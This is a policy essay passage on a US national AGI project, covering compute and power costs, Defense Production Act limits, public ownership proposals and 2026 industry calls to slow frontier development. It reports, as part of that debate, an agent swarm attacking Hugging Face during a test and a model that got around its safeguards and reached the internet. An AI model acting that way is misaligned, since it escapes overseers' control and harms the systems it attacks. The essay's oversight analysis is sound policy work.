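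Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. The project could use most of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies were planning to install in 2027, and building the power plants might cost only about $8 billion.

This power estimate looks much too low. Berg and Ho start with 10,200 watts for a server with eight chips and add 10% for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 38 gigawatts for 27 million chips. They then reasonably allow for newer chips being more efficient, but they also seem to multiply by the 0.4 from the table. A chip that reaches 40% of its theoretical speed still uses much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it spends part of its time moving data or waiting for it. Without multiplying by 0.4, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, more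 than twice the planned gas capacity. Even the smaller project in the table would need nearly 12 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho assumed that a national project would have all the money and political support it needed, though they neither recommended nor predicted one. They warned that a war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start a project but could also cut off the supply of chips. A sudden increase in demand could also raise prices. Developers usually work up to a large training run through a series of smaller ones, and more money would not easily speed this up. Congress had not funded a project by late 2026, so their target of the end of 2027 is almost certainly out of reach.

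### Private companies already spend more

The four largest technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, about three times the annual budget in the estimate. The comparison slightly understates what the government's money could do, because the companies are competing with each other and building mostly for customers. Still, frontier AI does not appear to be short of money. If the government spent another $244 billion a year on chips, some of that money would only raise chip prices.

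Harris and Harris had already concluded in April 2025 that the government could not easily pay for the whole project. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion that year, equal to almost 20% of the federal discretionary budget. They proposed that private investors keep funding more capable models, in return for profits from any that the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, because investors have little reason to fund these.

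This is a sensible way to divide the cost, but it would give investors a reason to insist that a model was safe to sell. Harris and Harris also suggest that the largest developers could merge and share the profits according to their market value. They admit that this could give the companies too much influence over the officials supervising them.

### What the government could add

#### Pooled computing power

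Berg and Ho calculate that combining the country's computing resources would allow a training run four to five times larger than the biggest single company could manage, even without extra power. They think this would let training runs reach a given size about a year sooner.

Merging AI efforts into one national project would require the government to take chips away from other work. Many of those chips run models for paying customers, whose payments help finance new data centres. The merger would also leave the country with fewer independent attempts to build artificial general intelligence. A single project would have to choose one main approach, whereas Operation Warp Speed could back six vaccines at once.

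#### Power and permits

Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build. Federal agencies could speed up their own permits, offer public land and give the project priority for turbines and transformers. This priority would not increase the supply of transformers, so other customers, such as electricity companies replacing old equipment, would wait longer.

According to Harris and Harris, Chinese factories are the only source of many components used in American data centres. China could slow a national project by quietly delaying deliveries, and the Americans might mistake this for ordinary supply problems.

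#### Protection against theft

Security is the best argument for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may need official help to stop a determined foreign government from stealing model weights. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work, and they can vet staff and help guard buildings.

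Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the need for security alone justifies a government project. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that security at private laboratories is so weak that they might as well hand superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to the Chinese government. He would have the most important researchers work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave.

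Harris and Harris go further and say that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how they reached this conclusion. The public cases they cite show that the threat is real, but not that every laboratory has lost its secrets. In one, a Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. In another, Chinese hackers obtained a key that gave them access to data held by Microsoft.

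Strict security could also keep many researchers out of the project. Harris and Harris say that a large share of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If the project excluded them, it would lose much of the talent it was supposed to bring together, and some might go to work in China.

The government could protect the companies without merging them. Harris and Harris want better security whether or not there is a national project. The obstacle may be the companies' incentives. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company tolerated weak security because it expected at most a light penalty from the government, while improving security would slow it down. If he is right, the government could achieve a lot by making strong security a condition of federal contracts.

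#### Time for safety

A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a competitor. Aschenbrenner argues that a merged American project could "spend some of our lead" over China on solving safety problems, since it would have no domestic competitor. He doubts that regulators could act quickly enough if AI began to improve itself, because officials might have to make important decisions every week with very little information.

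Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project could stop safely, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities, and either they or the leadership could call an emergency pause. Congress would give an expert board the legal power to block the training of a new model. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up to alert the president to crises. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

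The Commission recommended nothing like this. It told the government to race, and a director whose job was to beat China would find it hard to stop for three months because some test results were unclear. A merger could therefore replace commercial pressure to hurry with military pressure. The size of the lead also matters, because a project only a few weeks ahead of China would have very little time to pause.

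### What the Defense Production Act allows

Supporters of a national project often suggest that the president could create much of it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them first. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The DX rating is part of this system, as were the priority orders for Operation Warp Speed's suppliers.

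On the broadest reading of the act, the president could reserve so much computing power that no company could train a frontier model outside the government's project. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wording seems to permit this, but that experts disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The companies' ownership would not change, but the government would effectively control frontier training.

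Ball interprets the DX rating almost as broadly. He thinks it would put the government first in line for every new Nvidia chip, the chips already in American data centres and the companies' models, but would not allow it to seize private property. Berg and Ho, by contrast, say that the government could use the act to requisition power supplies. That is doubtful, because Congress let the original act's requisitioning provisions expire in 1953. The government can still require companies to fill its orders first, but it has to pay for what it gets.

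The act also limits the president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in any other way without serious disruption. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer might argue that this exception covers an unreleased model.

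The president's power to give contracts priority also does not cover employment contracts, so it cannot be used to make researchers work for the project. This could matter more than any of the other limits. The Allen Institute for AI lost key staff to Microsoft even though it had public money and new chips. A national project that took over a company's computers could lose that company's best people too.

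The courts might also object. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Judges often defer to presidents on national security, so a challenge to an AI order could fail. But the case could take months to settle, a serious problem for a project whose main purpose was speed.

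### Whether a rival would sabotage it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave a different reason for opposing a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country that openly tried to gain overwhelming power through AI would give its rivals a strong reason to stop it. Those rivals could begin with spying and cyberattacks, and might eventually attack the power supply or the data centres. They called the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

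Harris and Harris accept that sabotage is likely but say it is just as likely if private companies continue to do the work. In their view, China would try to steal or disrupt a dangerous model whoever owned it. They would secure American laboratories and delay China's progress before moving faster. They also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed impossible to control.

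Harris and Harris are probably right that private ownership would not protect a company on the verge of superintelligence, but it might make a difference before then. Chinese officials can treat a new chatbot as a commercial product, but they would find it hard to mistake the purpose of a programme that Congress had told to race for AGI. Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, which would give China a reason to retaliate before either side had built anything decisive. This could make both governments less willing to agree on limits.

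### The case for private ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests an alternative to a national project in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). One or more private companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy shares in them. The American government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign investors, including those in rival countries, could share in the profits and have some influence, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks this is the most realistic option if AGI is coming soon, because it is close to what already exists.

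He also thinks it would be fairer than an American national project. Only about 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. Suppose that every American had an equal share in the project and everyone else had nothing. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. He adds that private companies would pay taxes, which governments could spend on people who own no shares.

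The comparison is more accurate about who would get the money than about who would be in charge. A poor American has the same vote in an election as a rich one, but shareholders vote according to how many shares they have, and the richest 1% of people own nearly half the world's wealth. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes each. He accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence, but says they would have even less over an American government project, and that claim is hard to dispute.

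The promise not to nationalise is a weaker part of the plan. A future Congress could repeal it, and would be most tempted to do so if a company were about to build AGI. Bostrom would make that harder by spreading data centres across several countries, which could then seize them if the United States broke the promise. But this would also give spies more places to attack and make the data centres harder for the American government to protect.

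Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects government ownership of AI companies in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from a "soft" version in which it takes shares or part of the profits. He thinks both would reduce competition, reward companies with political connections, weaken the United States against other countries and threaten free speech.

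Thierer's best example is U.S. Steel. The Trump administration obtained special rights in the company when Japan's Nippon Steel bought it, then used them to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer warns that officials with similar rights in an AI company could pressure it over its models' output about politics.

He prefers broad taxes and general regulations to government ownership, but another of his examples suggests that officials can abuse regulation in much the same way. He criticises the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission for threatening broadcasters' licences over their news coverage, and the government does not own those broadcasters. Keeping AI companies private would not remove the danger to free speech if the government had broad powers to license their models.

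### Shares for the public, or all of the company

In 2026 the political debate shifted from building AGI to owning part of the companies that might build it. President Trump said in June that he was considering ways to give the public a stake. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) describes reports that officials had discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily and possibly using the returns to pay American households. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* says that industry figures had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

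In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that every leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) criticizes the idea as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Trump has not committed to it. When asked later whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

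The Trump administration's stake in Intel is a precedent for public ownership of part of an AI company. In 2025 the administration converted subsidies for chip factories into a stake of nearly 10%, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company could earn the public some money but would give the government little say over what the company trained.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. In June he introduced a bill, described by his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would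 vote the shares to block harmful decisions. At current prices the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5% would give each American just over $1,000.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share AI companies' profits because the companies built their models from books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people created. He also wants the public to be able to slow the technology down. Half the votes would give the government far more influence than 5% would, but Mollenkamp thinks the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

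Any large stake would give the government a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating companies whose success it profited from. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told CNA in *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that a government with shares would focus more on making its investment profitable. If Sanders's commission blocked a dangerous model and the companies' shares fell by a fifth, the public fund would lose $1.4 trillion. Politicians might be reluctant to approve such a decision once households expected an annual payment.

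The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies, because he believes AI is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich men. He first made the case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should receive nothing.

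That act does not let the president confiscate companies, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Congress could pass a new law authorising nationalisation, but the government would still have to pay for the companies, which Sanders's figures imply are worth about $14 trillion, nearly half of the country's annual GDP. The government could afford to nationalise a single struggling developer, but it could hardly buy the whole industry at today's prices.

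*Why we need a TVA for AI*, by Kim, a business professor, proposes a more limited form of public ownership modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority. In the 1920s, Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid to lease a government dam, and it later created the authority, a public corporation that supplies electricity across much of the South. An AI version could own power plants and data centres and rent them to several developers, perhaps on condition that they met strict security rules. The government would have some influence over large training runs without having to write the software or employ the researchers.

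### Who would control the result

Supporters and opponents of a national project both say they want to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Aschenbrenner worries that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He points out that Americans rely on elections, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders to keep the military in check, rather than on private ownership of nuclear weapons, and that these checks have lasted for more than two centuries. He says the special arrangements that AI companies made to govern themselves, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

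The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for that kind of oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom cites this history and warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating police work, propaganda and the armed forces. Aschenbrenner recognizes the problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's most important officials.

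Confirmation would also not solve a problem that his own argument raises. He says a chief executive would not need employees' cooperation to seize power, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. The same would be true of a president who controlled the system, so officers who refused an illegal order could stop the president only if they were still needed to carry it out.

Private competition would offer some protection, since no company could easily seize power while others had models of similar strength. But the protection would be weak if one company pulled far ahead, and a government-organised merger would remove it. Harris and Harris recommend controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could use the system unchecked. For example, using it could require separate approval from the project's director and from a board that the president could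 not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court has become increasingly sceptical of limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so Congress might have to give some of the approvals to people outside the executive branch. Congress would need to settle this before the project had a model powerful enough to be worth seizing.

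## Agreeing limits within the United States

A government can refuse to fund experiments it considers too dangerous. The United States did this in 2014 when it paused funding for some virus research, but the pause did not apply to privately funded work. Almost all frontier AI development is privately funded, so a similar limit on federally funded AI would not stop the leading companies. In 2026, two of those companies asked for limits on their own industry, while the president refused to slow it down.

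### The pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. This work is a small part of what biologists call gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams had adapted the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

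The pause halted 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later let 10 of them continue. Some of the halted work had an obvious medical purpose, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that researchers could test treatments. Officials also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily, because a funding decision could not force them to.

NIH ended the pause in December 2017. Under the rules that replaced it, a government panel had to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before the health department funded them. The panel reviewed only a few in its first years, and the rules still applied only to federally funded research. In 2022 Boston University researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it had not needed NIH's approval because it had paid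 for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had helped to develop the tools.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy, and to end funding for it in countries such as China and Iran. A grant recipient that broke the terms could lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Trump also asked officials for a plan to govern research done without federal money, including new legislation if they lacked the authority.

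Congress had already passed a law that applied to private laboratories. Anyone who wants to keep certain dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax or the Ebola virus, must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. Some experiments with them also need advance approval.

The funding pause constrained university virologists because they depend heavily on NIH money. AI companies do not depend on any research agency in that way. But the problem of defining which research to limit would also arise in AI. An experiment that teaches a model to find security flaws could help defenders or attackers, much as a virus adapted to mice can help test a drug.

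### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work. A 1954 law let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence. The commission then had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe.

A strict safety decision could delay the industry the Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to create. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as planned. They also said managers had discouraged them from raising the problem. Congress split the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

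Separation created a different bias, toward too much caution, because a safety regulator is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for reactors that produce cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, would be an awkward choice to regulate frontier AI because it now runs the Genesis Mission. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell for the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write enforceable AI safety standards. But Commerce has been taking shares in chip companies, and strict limits on AI could make those shares less valuable.

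### The argument over pace

Employees of frontier AI companies gave the 2026 dispute its slogan with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They have some influence because they are hard to replace. In a later essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that he uses this influence by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for a new testing method, which a competitor can copy easily, than for a delay.

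By early September, OpenAI was also asking for restraint, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Slower research might therefore have helped its existing business as well as safety.

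The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

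1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

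Anthropic committed immediately to the first step. Without it, the second would be hard to enforce, because a company could promise to slow down and secretly continue. Amodei did not want to stop training altogether. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

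In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Trump rejected the calls for new guardrails in mid-September and said later that month that the country would not slow down. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. Unlike the virus pause, the Accord covers privately funded work, but it is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it.

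In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its report is due after 120 days, or around the start of February 2027 if the count starts with his appointment. The Force could recommend binding limits, but Congress would have to make them legally enforceable against companies that refused.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

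Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had experienced no security incident and wanted more time to prevent one. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so the company expected to make up some of the lost time.

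Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work.

Amodei wanted Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a general limit on the pace of frontier development. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives more detail on the last two. The speed limit would include a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. For the general limit, Congress could restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI, or forbid them to train and release models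 above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. Amodei preferred the second option and would leave the thresholds to the regulator.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days and could make no progress on the next one during the waiting period. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

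Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had suitable safeguards before its models crossed each new threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that OpenAI wanted common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models in September, after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

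Such thresholds need a measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct word fragments in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct fragment of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. But developers divide text into fragments differently, which can make comparisons of perplexity misleading. If one model splits a passage into 100 fragments and has a perplexity of 16, and another splits it into 200 and has a perplexity of 4, both give the whole passage the same probability, because 16¹⁰⁰ = 4²⁰⁰.

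OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that results from different companies were hard to compare. A regulator could fix the problem in the example above by measuring prediction per character on a secret set of texts. Reinforcement learning would be harder to deal with, because it can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a cyberattack without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity could therefore be one useful warning sign, but a limit based on it alone would miss some of the abilities that worry people most.

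The two companies also differ in how much they have said about enforcement. Amodei wants a public body that could block dangerous models, while OpenAI did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a critical software blogger, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its October share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Embedded evaluators could confirm future delays if they saw the training schedule before it changed and could publish their findings.

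### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* (2026). Data centres were an important issue in several races, and voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on them, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

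From January, Democrats will control the committees and can subpoena documents and testimony. Their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could more easily ignore that request in November than a subpoena in January.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats before the election, so if Democrats and their allies gained seven seats and lost none, they would have 54 and still need six Republicans. Trump also keeps his veto (Revell, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, 2026). Congress can override a veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) counted 237 House seats for the Democrats on 11 November, with 51 races undecided. Even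 winning all 51 would have given them 288, two short of the number needed.

Limits could win some Republican votes. National Law Review reports that there are already two bipartisan bills on frontier AI, and that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation. Democrats could also attach limits to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find harder to veto. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, expects a bill on frontier models to pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review is more doubtful, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. Hearings therefore look much more likely than a law.

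### The fear of losing to China

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China gets closer or moves ahead. Each month of delay could weaken the United States militarily, while the safety benefit is hard to measure. Politicians who support a limit could be blamed if China caught up, and would probably get no credit if the limit prevented an accident.

Amodei shares some of this fear. He opposes a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways. He supports three bills intended to tighten controls on advanced chips.

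Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. If American companies were less than a year ahead, chip controls would also have to delay China, or China would have to accept limits of its own. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are much easier to defend because they would use up only a small part of a lead of several months.

### The cost of delaying a model

A company that delays a model loses customers to competitors and still has to pay for its chips and staff. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. The company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

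If every company delays by the same amount, none loses customers to the others. The industry would still earn less from new models in the short run, but it might save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would benefit AI companies financially because each generation of models costs so much more to develop than the last. Investors would see a clearer route to profits if the companies did not have to keep spending billions to keep up with each other.

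Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay, though the evidence is weak. UA.News reported that the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes that day, so funds that track the indexes had to buy it. A six-week delay may also be too short to affect sales much, and Anthropic had released new versions of two models three weeks earlier.

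Suppliers would have less to gain from a joint delay than developers. Nvidia could lose chip orders even if the developers saved money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down.

### Antitrust law

American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, because it leaves customers with less choice and often higher prices. Anthropic could delay its model without this legal risk because it decided alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to delay together, customers might have been able to sue both.

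The law on joint research would not protect AI companies that agreed to a joint slowdown, because it excludes most agreements that limit the members' other research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back competition in pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. They had presented the programme as cooperation in the public interest, much as AI companies would present a joint slowdown.

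A safety argument might not help in court. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Judges could tell AI companies that only Congress can make an exception for them.

The companies know about the problem. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination will need government support. There are several ways around it:

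- Companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.
- They can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. A favourable answer makes a federal case unlikely, but states and private customers could still sue.
- The Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would do. It is unclear whether an agreement to produce less, or to produce it later, could qualify.
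- Congress could pass an exemption for agreements that a regulator had approved, perhaps for two years at a time.

An exemption should cover only the delay and the safety information that the companies need to share. If their executives could also discuss prices or divide up customers, they might keep the delay going for the wrong reasons.

### Rules that protect the leaders

A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. It may also persuade officials to require the safety methods it already uses. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to gain this kind of advantage. Critics found more evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the section on whether federal rules would override state laws.

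Amodei now says that federal rules should mostly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further. He also says that a company that obeys the rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both positions would burden Anthropic, which makes the accusation less convincing. He wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he has not said where the threshold is.

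The economist Alex Tabarrok replies more generally that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas AI has become a public issue, and businesses tend to lose influence when voters are paying attention. That may be true of the vote in Congress, but it is less reassuring about the years afterwards, when a regulator revises technical standards that few voters read.

The type of limit also affects which companies benefit. If the government froze each company's compute at its present level, the largest would stay the largest. A ban on training models above a certain ability without safeguards would stop the leader first, and its competitors could catch up until they reached the same threshold. Amodei describes both kinds of limit and prefers the second, which is less favourable to the leading company.

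### Agencies that need the companies' help

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have together promised the Genesis Mission $1.5 billion in computing, software and other support. Energy Department scientists will plan projects around these donations. If the department then criticised a donor's safety practices, it could lose computing time that Congress had refused to pay for. Officials could see that risk without any threat from the donor.

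One answer is to keep the regulator out of the donation programme. Another body could do the testing, funded by Congress or by compulsory fees on every frontier company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Such a fee is safer than a gift because a company cannot withdraw it after an unfavourable decision.

The Energy Department would probably still have to help, since its laboratories employ many of the people who can judge whether a model can provide too much information about nuclear weapons. The department could pay for the computers used in that work. This would cost far less than replacing all the donations, and the testers would not have to rely on help from a company whose model they might have to fail.

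### What funding terms could limit

An agency can write limits into its agreement with a company, much as NIH can attach conditions to a grant. These limits would apply only to the funded work, unless the company accepted wider terms or Congress passed a law covering the rest of its research.

| Limit | Funding terms | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before a funded model's release | Enough | Needed for privately funded models |
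| Secure storage of a funded model's weights | Enough | Needed for privately funded models |
| A wait before a funded model helps to build its successor | Enough | Needed for an industry-wide wait |
| Evaluators inside the company | Enough for the funded project, or for the whole company if it agrees | Needed if the company refuses |
| A cap on all of a company's training | Enough only if the company agrees | Needed if the company refuses |
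| Limits on companies outside the consortium | No effect | Needed |
| Antitrust protection for a joint slowdown | Not enough | Needed, unless the Defense Production Act applies |
| Fines, or a ban on a private model's release | Not enough | Needed |

The terms would have to be precise. A consortium might agree, for example, that once a shared model passed a specified test of hacking ability, every member would stop training it until an outside team had approved its security. The agency could pay in stages and withhold the next payment if a member refused to stop. It should also control the computers or the weights, because a company that already had both could give up the money and keep training.

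Company-wide terms are possible but harder to defend. Congress would have to give the agency enough authority to impose them, and the Constitution also limits them. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require private groups to adopt its position on prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A ban on publishing privately funded AI research could face a similar challenge. A rule about securing model weights would probably be easier to defend.

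The government could also reduce the antitrust risk by setting the limits itself and signing a separate agreement with each company, as the Energy Department did with its supercomputer vendors. If the companies negotiated the limits among themselves first, a court might still treat them as an agreement between competitors.

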